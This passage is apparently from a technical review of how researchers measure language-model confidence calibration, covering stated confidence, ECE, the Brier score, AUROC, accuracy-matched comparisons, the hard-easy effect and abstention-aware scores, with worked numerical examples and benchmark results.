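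*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports its gaps of 60 to 78 points between stated confidence and accuracy for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard test. On four easier tests, the same models showed no consistent difference between the calibration errors of stated confidence and token probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that may explain why the results depend on the test. Three other small open models, answering mathematics questions, stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and their stated confidence clustered at the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. A model that almost always states about 90% confidence will look well calibrated on an easy test and badly overconfident on a hard one. Both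 findings come only from small open models, and the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash suggest that newer models can do much better, at least on trivia.

### Confidence before and after answering

A researcher can ask a model for its confidence before or after it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) formalizes the difference. Let x be the question, z the model's reasoning, ŷ its answer, and c equal 1 if the answer is right. Confidence before answering estimates P(c = 1 | x), the chance that the model will get the question right, while confidence after answering estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), the chance that this particular answer is right.

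Suppose a model attempts the same question ten times and is right six times. Before each attempt, the correct confidence is 60%. After each attempt, the ideal confidence would be close to 100% if the answer is right and close to 0% if it is wrong. Confidence before answering can separate easy questions from hard ones, which is useful for deciding whether to look something up, but it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

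*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes a signal of the first kind called P(IK), for "I know". The researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions were good on familiar types of questions but poorly calibrated on new ones.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence, as a percentage, before and after they answered each question. The models answered in a separate prompt, and the second request for confidence showed them the question and their answer. The questions were 750 from TriviaQA, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

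| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
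| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

On trivia, calibration was almost the same whether the model gave its confidence before or after answering. Recalling a name takes few steps, so producing the answer gives the model little new information. In mathematics, Claude's confidence before answering was no better than chance at predicting which answers would be right, but its confidence afterwards was fairly good. On logic puzzles, Claude became more overconfident after answering, perhaps because its reasoning convinced it whether or not that reasoning was sound. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut some of that reasoning short. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across closed and open models, with 1,800 questions per subject. Confidence was usually a little better after answering, and the improvement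 was largest in mathematics.

Kale also had native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, write 201 questions about local events from regional news. These are closer to hard-to-verify questions than trivia is, since few sources record the answers. For confidence given before answering, the calibration error on these questions was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude. For confidence given after answering, the errors were 0.287 and 0.255, still much higher than on trivia. Translating the English questions into Marathi changed the errors by at most 0.051, so unfamiliar facts seem to matter more than an unfamiliar language. However, the local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, and Kale warns against attributing the whole difference in error to their being local.

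Asking for confidence after the model has answered helps only if the confidence depends on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this with ten confidence methods and 11 models, from open models with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated how much more the confidence varied between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On science questions, the difference was 18 points for P(True) but only 3 for stated confidence. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it was 25 and 7. For P(IK) it was zero, because P(IK) never uses the answer. Stated confidence in these models therefore depended mostly on the question, even when the prompt asked about the answer.

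The usual scores, calibration error and AUROC, can fail to show that a confidence signal ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a signal based only on how hard each question was. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, better than many real signals achieve. However, a low score on their own measure is not always a fault, because a perfect signal would give two different wrong answers the same low confidence.

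### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

A chat model's input is divided into the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in one or the other, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own reply, the opposite of what would be expected if they tended to defer to users.

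On MMLU, the six open models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, gave their own answers more confidence by an average of 15.8 points when measured by P(True), 18.1 points when asked for a percentage, and 26.8 points when asked to choose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, showed smaller increases of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The increase varied widely among the open models. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own answers 1.5 points more confidence, and Qwen3 30B gave its own 35.4 points more.

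The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Their main experiment doesn't quite test this, because they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including those it would never have chosen. This also affects how the calibration results should be read. One option in four is right, so the average confidence should be 25%, and the models were above that under either presentation. Any change that lowered their confidence would therefore have improved their calibration.

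The effect persisted without answer options. On arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, the average rises for the six open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. Prompt wording may explain part of the effect, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend showing the model its answer as if the user had supplied it. Doing so lowered GPT-5.2's mean confidence by 11.2 points. The same drop in the running example would reduce mean confidence from 78.75% to 67.55% and the confidence gap from 16.25 points to about 5. Using this method with an underconfident model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in *ConfidenceBench*, would be a mistake because it would probably widen the gap.

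### Rewording or translating the confidence prompt

Rewording the request for confidence can change the number even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues kept each model's 99 answers fixed and tested two new prompts. One asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Confidence differed from the original prompt's by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%, equivalent to three to seven of the 80 attempts in the running example. Claude Sonnet 5 ran with its default level of randomness, so some of the change in its confidence may be due to chance.

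Xia and colleagues found much less variation. Across ten wordings, the standard deviation was only 1 or 2 points for stated confidence and 5 to 7 points for P(True). But they reworded the instruction to answer the question, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", whereas Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence. Confidence that hardly varies from answer to answer will also vary little across wordings, and a model that writes 95% after every answer would have a standard deviation of zero.

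Sometimes a model stops giving a readable confidence when the prompt is reworded. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that, under one paraphrase of the task, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five tests and in fewer than 80% on the other two. Under three other wordings, it usually did so in more than 80% of replies. Among the other four main models, only Phi-4-mini fell below 80%, with 76% on one test under the same paraphrase. Unreadable confidence was therefore far more a problem with one model and one prompt than a general weakness of small models.

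The rule for handling missing confidence values can matter more than the wording. Suppose that in the running example, 10 of the 30 answers at 60% had come without a readable confidence, and 4 of those 10 were right. If the grader enters 100% for each, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, mean confidence rises to 83.75% and the confidence gap to 21.25 points. If the researcher leaves those 10 answers out, 46 of the remaining 70 are right, mean confidence is 81.4%, and the gap is 15.7 points.

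The language of the prompt has a small effect on average but sometimes a very large one on a single answer. Yeom and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked the true-or-false question in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. In every language, they read the probability of the English words "True" and "False". Calibration error differed by up to 0.04 between languages. It was lowest in French on all three sets and highest in Korean or Chinese. AUROC differed by at most 0.02.

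These differences are modest for models whose calibration error averaged between 0.27 and 0.37. But one correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. That case matters more than the average to anyone who uses P(True) to decide whether to trust a single answer. The experiment covers only P(True) and small open models, so it is unknown whether larger models behave the same way.

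### Questions with several right answers

MACE, a test that Wang, Ni and colleagues built, shows how a confidence signal can fail when a question has several right answers. It contains 12,000 questions on six subjects, including award winners, holders of political office and rivers. A quarter of the questions have one right answer, and the others have two, four or six. The researchers controlled the number of right answers by changing the limits in a fixed question. For example, "Name one person who received this award between these years" has more right answers when the years are further apart. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, or generated them by rule for the mathematics questions. Ten experts then removed errors and filled in missing answers.

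They tried 15 confidence methods on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, given as percentages, are typical.

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
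| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

When a question has more right answers, accuracy rises but every confidence signal falls, and agreement falls furthest. With one right answer, the model looks overconfident by 3.3 points when agreement is used as its confidence. With six, it looks underconfident by 25.8 points using agreement, but overconfident by 30.6 points using stated confidence.

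Agreement between samples can understate a model's confidence when a question has several right answers. One of the questions asks for a person who received the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. Suppose a model gives each name half the time. Every reply is right, so its accuracy is 100%. But in 20 samples each name appears about ten times, so agreement is about 50% and the model looks underconfident by about 50 points. With k right answers given equally often, agreement would be about 1/k.

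Now suppose another model alternates between Perl and a physicist who did not win. Its agreement is also 50%, and so is its accuracy. Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, so it doesn't distinguish these two models.

Token probability falls for the same reason. A model that has learned both winners gives about 0.5 to the first token of "Martin" and 0.5 to that of "Frederick". The remaining tokens of either name are then nearly certain, so the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5. Adjusting for length removes much of the drop, since the geometric mean of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 is 0.84. This probably helps explain why token probability fell by less than 7 points in the table while agreement fell by more than 15. P(True) largely avoids the problem because the model is only asked whether Perl won, which doesn't depend on whether someone else also won.

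When the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 5.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's greater knowledge led it to give a wider range of plausible answers, which made it appear less confident.

A few such questions are enough to distort a result. Suppose a researcher replaced the stated percentages in the running example with agreement, and agreement matched accuracy, at 76% for the first 50 answers and 40% for the other 30. The confidence gap would be zero. If ten of the first 50 questions had a second right answer that the model gave equally often, agreement on those ten would halve to 38%. Mean confidence would fall from 62.5% to 57.75%, and the model would look underconfident by 4.75 points even though its accuracy had not changed.

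Agreement was still better at picking out wrong answers than the signals least affected by how many right answers a question had. When Wang, Ni and colleagues mixed all the questions together, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.753, but that was higher than for any of the other 14 methods. P(True) scored 0.667 and stated confidence 0.558.

The researchers' own remedy is to add up the token probabilities of all the sampled replies, so that Perl and Reines both add to the model's confidence. This raised AUROC on the mixed questions to 0.767. The total also includes the probabilities of wrong answers, so the method depends on each wrong answer being improbable. That will not hold for a misconception that the model repeats every time. The total can also exceed 1, because repeated samples count more than once. It can rank answers, but a researcher would have to convert it to a probability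 before calculating a confidence gap.

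## Comparing confidence with accuracy

The confidence gap of 16.25 points in the running example is the difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half has a gap of zero. Researchers therefore use measures that compare confidence with accuracy in smaller groups of answers, or one answer at a time. The same 80 answers can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

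### Calibration error

A reliability diagram is a graph of accuracy against confidence. To draw one, a researcher groups answers with similar confidence into bins and plots a point for each bin. The horizontal position is the bin's mean confidence and the vertical position is the share of its answers that are right. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. The running example gives two points, one at 90% confidence and 76% accuracy, the other at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy. Both are below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident.

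Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with more weight for bins that hold more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. For the running example, the ECE is (50/80) × 0.14 + (30/80) × 0.20, or 0.1625. It equals the confidence gap because both bins are overconfident. If 24 of the 30 answers at 60% confidence had been right instead of 12, that bin would have been 20 points underconfident. The ECE would still be 0.1625, but the confidence gap would fall to 1.25 points.

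Some researchers use root-mean-square calibration error, which squares each bin's distance before averaging and then takes the square root. For the running example it is √(0.625 × 0.14² + 0.375 × 0.20²), or 0.165. It is never lower than the ECE (*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, 2026). The two are close here because the two bins have similar errors, but they differ more when a few answers have very large errors. If a tenth of a model's answers were 90 points overconfident and the rest were perfectly calibrated, the ECE would be 0.09 and the root-mean-square error 0.285. Calibration errors from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

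### How the bins affect calibration error

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. In the variant above, where 24 of the 30 answers at 60% are right, putting all 80 answers into one bin lowers the ECE from 0.1625 to 0.0125, because underconfidence at 60% offsets most of the overconfidence at 90%. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, ignoring chance variation, binning can only lower the apparent calibration error.

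Narrow bins have the opposite fault and overstate the error. If every answer had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model's answers at 90% confidence would be 0.1 from the diagonal when right (nine times in ten) and 0.9 from it when wrong, for an average error of 0.18. Even with sensible bins, a perfectly calibrated model that gave the running example's 80 confidences would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, because the share of right answers in a bin rarely matches the confidence exactly. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of answers, so a test with eight times as many answers would have twice as many bins.

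Models also favour round numbers, which often fall on the boundary between two bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU clustered at values such as 90%, 95% and 100%, and that its ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. When a model states only a few values, giving each its own bin avoids the problem, as in the running example. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins while accuracy rises from each bin to the next. This method works only if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

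### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower score is better. In the running example, a right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 38 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36 = 18.5, and dividing by 80 gives 0.231. More than half of the total comes from the 12 wrong answers at 90%.

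A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability it really assigns to being right. If that probability is p and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p, so the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence matches the true probability. With p at 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The squaring is needed because, if the penalty were the plain difference between confidence and outcome, exaggerating could lower the expected penalty. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, it would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%.

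The ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since a model can bring it to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score for *ConfidenceBench* partly because it rewards truthful reporting. However, their prompt does not tell the models how they will be scored, so the score would change a model's behaviour only if developers used it in training.

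*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes how to split the Brier score into a calibration term and a refinement term. In the running example, the calibration term is 0.027, the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The refinement term is the remaining 0.204, the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) within each confidence level. It falls only if the model separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, so better calibration cannot reduce it.

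### Discrimination and constant confidence

AUROC, the measure of discrimination in the previous section, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 50 right and 30 wrong answers in the running example form 1,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 38 × 18 = 684 of them, and the two are tied in 38 × 12 + 12 × 18 = 672. The AUROC is therefore (684 + 672 / 2) / 1,500 = 0.68. Confidence assigned at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

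AUROC uses only the ranking of the answers, so it does not detect overconfidence. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC the same, as does any other change that keeps the order. The table compares the running example with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same 80 answers.

| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as in the running example | 0.1625 | 0.231 | 0.68 |
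| 62.5% for every answer | 0 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 76% in place of 90%, and 40% in place of 60% | 0 | 0.204 | 0.68 |

The second row shows a constant model of the kind that Yona and colleagues describe, which is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. It has nearly the same Brier score as the original model, because the original's better ranking almost exactly offsets its overconfidence. The last row shows that relabelling the original's two confidence levels would correct its overconfidence without reducing its discrimination. Relabelling could not give the constant model any discrimination.

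A model can also be well calibrated over a whole test but poorly calibrated on every topic in it. Suppose 40 of the 80 answers are about history, with 34 right (85%), and 40 are about medicine, with 16 right (40%). A model that states 62.5% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero overall, but it is 22.5 points underconfident in history and 22.5 points overconfident in medicine.

AUROC can mislead in the same way. A model that states 85% for every history answer and 40% for every medical one is perfectly calibrated on both topics. Its AUROC over the whole test is 0.74, higher than the running example's 0.68, but within each topic it is 0.5, because its confidence reflects only which topic is harder. The difficulty-based signal that Xia and colleagues simulated scored well for the same reason. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier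 test of four models on TriviaQA in which each model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better in some subject areas than in others.

### How accuracy changes calibration error

A more accurate model can have a lower ECE even if it is no better at judging its own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive this for the common case in which every bin is overconfident. Let a be the model's accuracy, μ₁ its mean confidence on right answers and μ₀ its mean confidence on wrong ones. When every bin is overconfident, the distances all point the same way, so the ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence is aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀, which gives

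ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

The expression in brackets can't be negative, so higher accuracy never raises the ECE as long as μ₁ and μ₀ stay the same.

In the running example, μ₁ is 0.828 and μ₀ is 0.72, so the ECE is 0.72 − 0.625 × 0.892, or 0.1625 as before. Suppose the model gets 60 of the 80 answers right instead of 50, and still gives 90% confidence to 76% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Both bins are still overconfident, so the formula holds, and the ECE falls to 0.72 − 0.75 × 0.892, or 0.051. This is a drop of more than two thirds, although the model assigns confidence to right and wrong answers just as before and the AUROC is still 0.68.

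The improvement helps someone who relies on the numbers, because an answer at 90% confidence is now right about 85% of the time instead of 76%. But it does not show that the model has become better at recognising its errors. Yang and colleagues compared larger models with smaller ones, and models in a thinking mode with the same models outside it. Across 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

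### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare two models' calibration without this effect. One of them, the instance-aligned comparison, keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the models have the same accuracy on those questions. It kept a median of 78% of the questions.

The distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers. If models A and B have accuracies a_A and a_B, where a_A is higher, each of model A's right answers gets a weight of a_B / a_A and each of its wrong answers gets a weight of (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A). Model A's weighted accuracy then equals model B's accuracy.

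In the candidate-aligned comparison, the researchers pool the two models' answers to each question. Each model then gives its confidence in every answer in the pool, including the other model's.

The results for stated confidence on TriviaQA show how much the choice can matter. Qwen2.5 7B answered 41.4% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B answered 71.7% correctly.

| Comparison | ECE, 7B model | ECE, 72B model | Better calibrated |
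|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.328 | 0.206 | 72B |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 | 7B, barely |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 | 7B |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 | 72B |

The researchers made 720 comparisons across five tests, eight pairs of open models, three confidence signals, and both the ECE and the Brier score. In 265 of them (37%), the model that looked better calibrated before the correction looked worse after it. Some of these reversals were as narrow as the instance-aligned one in the table. To see which could be due to chance, the researchers redrew the questions at random 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. In 122 cases (17% of all comparisons), the reversal held in at least 95% of the redrawn samples. Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

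The reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident, which is a serious weakness. For example, the relabelled model from the earlier table states 76% and 40% and has an ECE of zero. Comparing it with a model that is right half the time would mean weighting its right answers by 0.8 and its wrong ones by 1.33, which would raise its ECE to 0.109. Yang and colleagues state that the method assumes confidence among right answers, and among wrong ones, would be comparable at the lower accuracy. A well-calibrated model breaks that assumption, because its confidence would also have fallen if harder questions had lowered its accuracy.

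The instance-aligned comparison has a similar problem. It mostly drops questions that only the stronger model got right, which makes the stronger model look more overconfident and the weaker one less so. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the corrections themselves. The candidate-aligned comparison avoids this because it doesn't select answers by whether they were right, although it partly tests how well a model evaluates another model's answers. Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned comparison as the default, but the candidate-aligned comparison, read alongside AUROC, seems a safer basis for saying that one model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than another's does. The uncorrected ECE is the right measure for someone who only wants to know how far to trust a model's percentages.

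AUROC depends on which questions a test contains, though not on the proportion of right answers. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared token probability in English and 16 African languages, using translations of the same MMLU questions and seven open models. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When he matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, the difference almost disappeared, because the models' confidence also ranked their answers poorly on those questions. When he instead compared the languages on questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the difference remained. Matching accuracy can therefore hide a real weakness, and Grimbly recommends reporting the difference both with and without an adjustment for difficulty.

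*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends a measure from psychology, the M-ratio, for tests on which accuracy varies. The M-ratio compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it could, given the model's ability at the task. A value of 1 means the confidence reflects all the available information. In principle, the M-ratio is independent of accuracy and overconfidence, but the paper acknowledges that recent work disputes this.

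### Hard and easy questions

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 models, using six sets of questions. They preregistered the study by recording their planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

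Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test.

An older objection from psychology to findings like this is that sorting questions by how well the model did on them partly creates the pattern. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model takes several ten-question tests and states 60% confidence for every answer. By luck, it will get 40% right on some tests and 80% on others. A researcher who then labels the 40% tests hard and the 80% tests easy will find 20 points of overconfidence on the hard tests and 20 points of underconfidence on the easy ones, although the model's confidence was correct throughout.

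This objection does not apply to LifeEval, one of the six sets. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks for the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues set the difficulty of each question from US government life tables, without using the models' answers. They also scored each guess by the probability, according to the tables, that it would fall within the range, so luck did not affect the scores. They disclose that they adopted this scoring rule after preregistering the study.

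The effect was still there. For guesses that had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses that had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Random errors in confidence would tend to average out, so the difference of nearly 25 points for the one-year guesses suggests that the models systematically adjusted too little for difficulty.

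The objection also applies in part to the other five sets. The researchers compared them by how well the models did, and the sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. Luck matters little in a set of about 1,000 questions, but the LSAT results are based on 86 of the original 230, because the researchers kept only questions that got a usable reply from every model.

The effect was also far weaker in some models than in others. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as questions became harder. A value of 0 means that confidence fully followed difficulty, and a value of about 1 means that it ignored difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.05. The reasoning models' mean confidence was 53.5%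 and their mean score was 54.2%, so overall they were hardly miscalibrated. However, estimating a lifespan from two facts is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), one earlier study found the hard-easy effect in larger models, while smaller models were overconfident on both easy and hard tasks. Another found that giving models more room to reason made them more overconfident, so the advantage of reasoning models on LifeEval may not carry over to other questions.

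### What *ConfidenceBench* found

*ConfidenceBench* reports these scores for commercial models released in 2025 and early 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked each model every question three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, words at given places in well-known books, and facts that should be unavailable to a model. One person also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated here from the accuracies, is the Brier score a model would get if it always gave its average accuracy as its confidence.

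| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
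| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score. Gemini was right more often, which by itself lowers the score, but Claude's confidence lowered its score by more, to 0.079 below the constant-confidence figure, compared with 0.040 below for Gemini. By this measure, the human tester's confidence was more informative than any model's in the table, but one person is a small sample.

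Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Such a guesser gets a low score by being perfectly calibrated and predictably wrong. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score worse, at 0.22, although its answers would be far more useful. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the random baseline but better than if it had always stated its overall accuracy, so its confidence helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by stating 69% every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence was misleading.

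Small differences in ECE between the best models mean little, since each run had at most 200 answers in ten bins and chance alone produces some calibration error. On questions about unknowable facts, the models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than one time in four, so the answer options probably contained clues. If so, the models' underconfidence on these questions is partly a result of how the test was written.

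### Calibration and discrimination in agents

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University, tests agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports results on two tests for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded.

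Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page summarizes the result as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates". The paper reports better calibration on both GAIA and τ-bench, but discrimination failed to improve noticeably only on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, although most models' confidence was still almost useless for telling which tasks they had completed correctly. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks because the researchers excluded 24 that an earlier review had found faulty. Excluding them noticeably improved measured calibration, since a confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when a faulty key marks it wrong.

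The formula for AUROC printed in the paper gives no credit for ties. Under it, the running example would score 0.456 instead of 0.68, and a model with constant confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. If the researchers calculated their results this way, agents that state the same few round numbers would look worse at discrimination than they are, and a newer model could appear worse than an older one just because its confidence was more uniform.

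The agents' accuracy rose steadily over the same period. The formula Yang and colleagues derived implies that this would have lowered the calibration error of overconfident agents even if they had become no better at judging their own work. Higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC, which may partly explain why AUROC did not improve on GAIA.

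## Counting answers the model declines to give

The model in the running example attempted 80 questions and declined the other 20, for example by replying "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention. Most of the measures so far have used only the 80 attempted questions. Some measures count an abstention as a failure, while others count it as neutral or even desirable. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

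### Five scores from the same replies

Suppose a second, more cautious model takes the same test. It answers 40 of the 100 questions, gets 35 right and 5 wrong, and declines 60.

| Measure | Calculation for the running example | Running example | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 50 / 100 | 50% | 35% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 50 / 80 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| F-score | 2 × 50 / (100 + 80) | 0.556 | 0.500 |
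| Right minus wrong | 50 − 30 | +20 | +30 |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly | 30 / (30 + 20) | 60% | 7.7% |

The model in the running example has higher accuracy over all questions and a higher F-score, while the cautious model does better on every other measure. Someone who can check each answer may prefer the first model because it gives more correct answers. Most hard-to-verify questions don't allow that check, which is more reason to prefer the cautious model.

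Accuracy on all questions counts a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't penalize abstentions, so a model could answer one easy question, decline the other 99 and score 100%. SimpleQA summarizes the two with an F-score, their harmonic mean. With c right answers and m attempts on n questions, the F-score equals 2c / (n + m). One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess with probability p of being right therefore raises the F-score on average whenever p is more than half the current score. That threshold is 27.8% for the running example and at most 50% for any model.

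The measure in the last row, often called the hallucination rate, can get worse when a model gives more right answers. If the running example had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, its rate would have risen from 60% (30/50) to 61.2% (30/49). A model with 70 right answers, 30 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a rate of 100%, although it made no more errors than the running example. "Hallucination rate" can also mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 30% here. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

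### AA-Omniscience scores and results

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the test's two main measures from the numbers of correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and declined (a) answers:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

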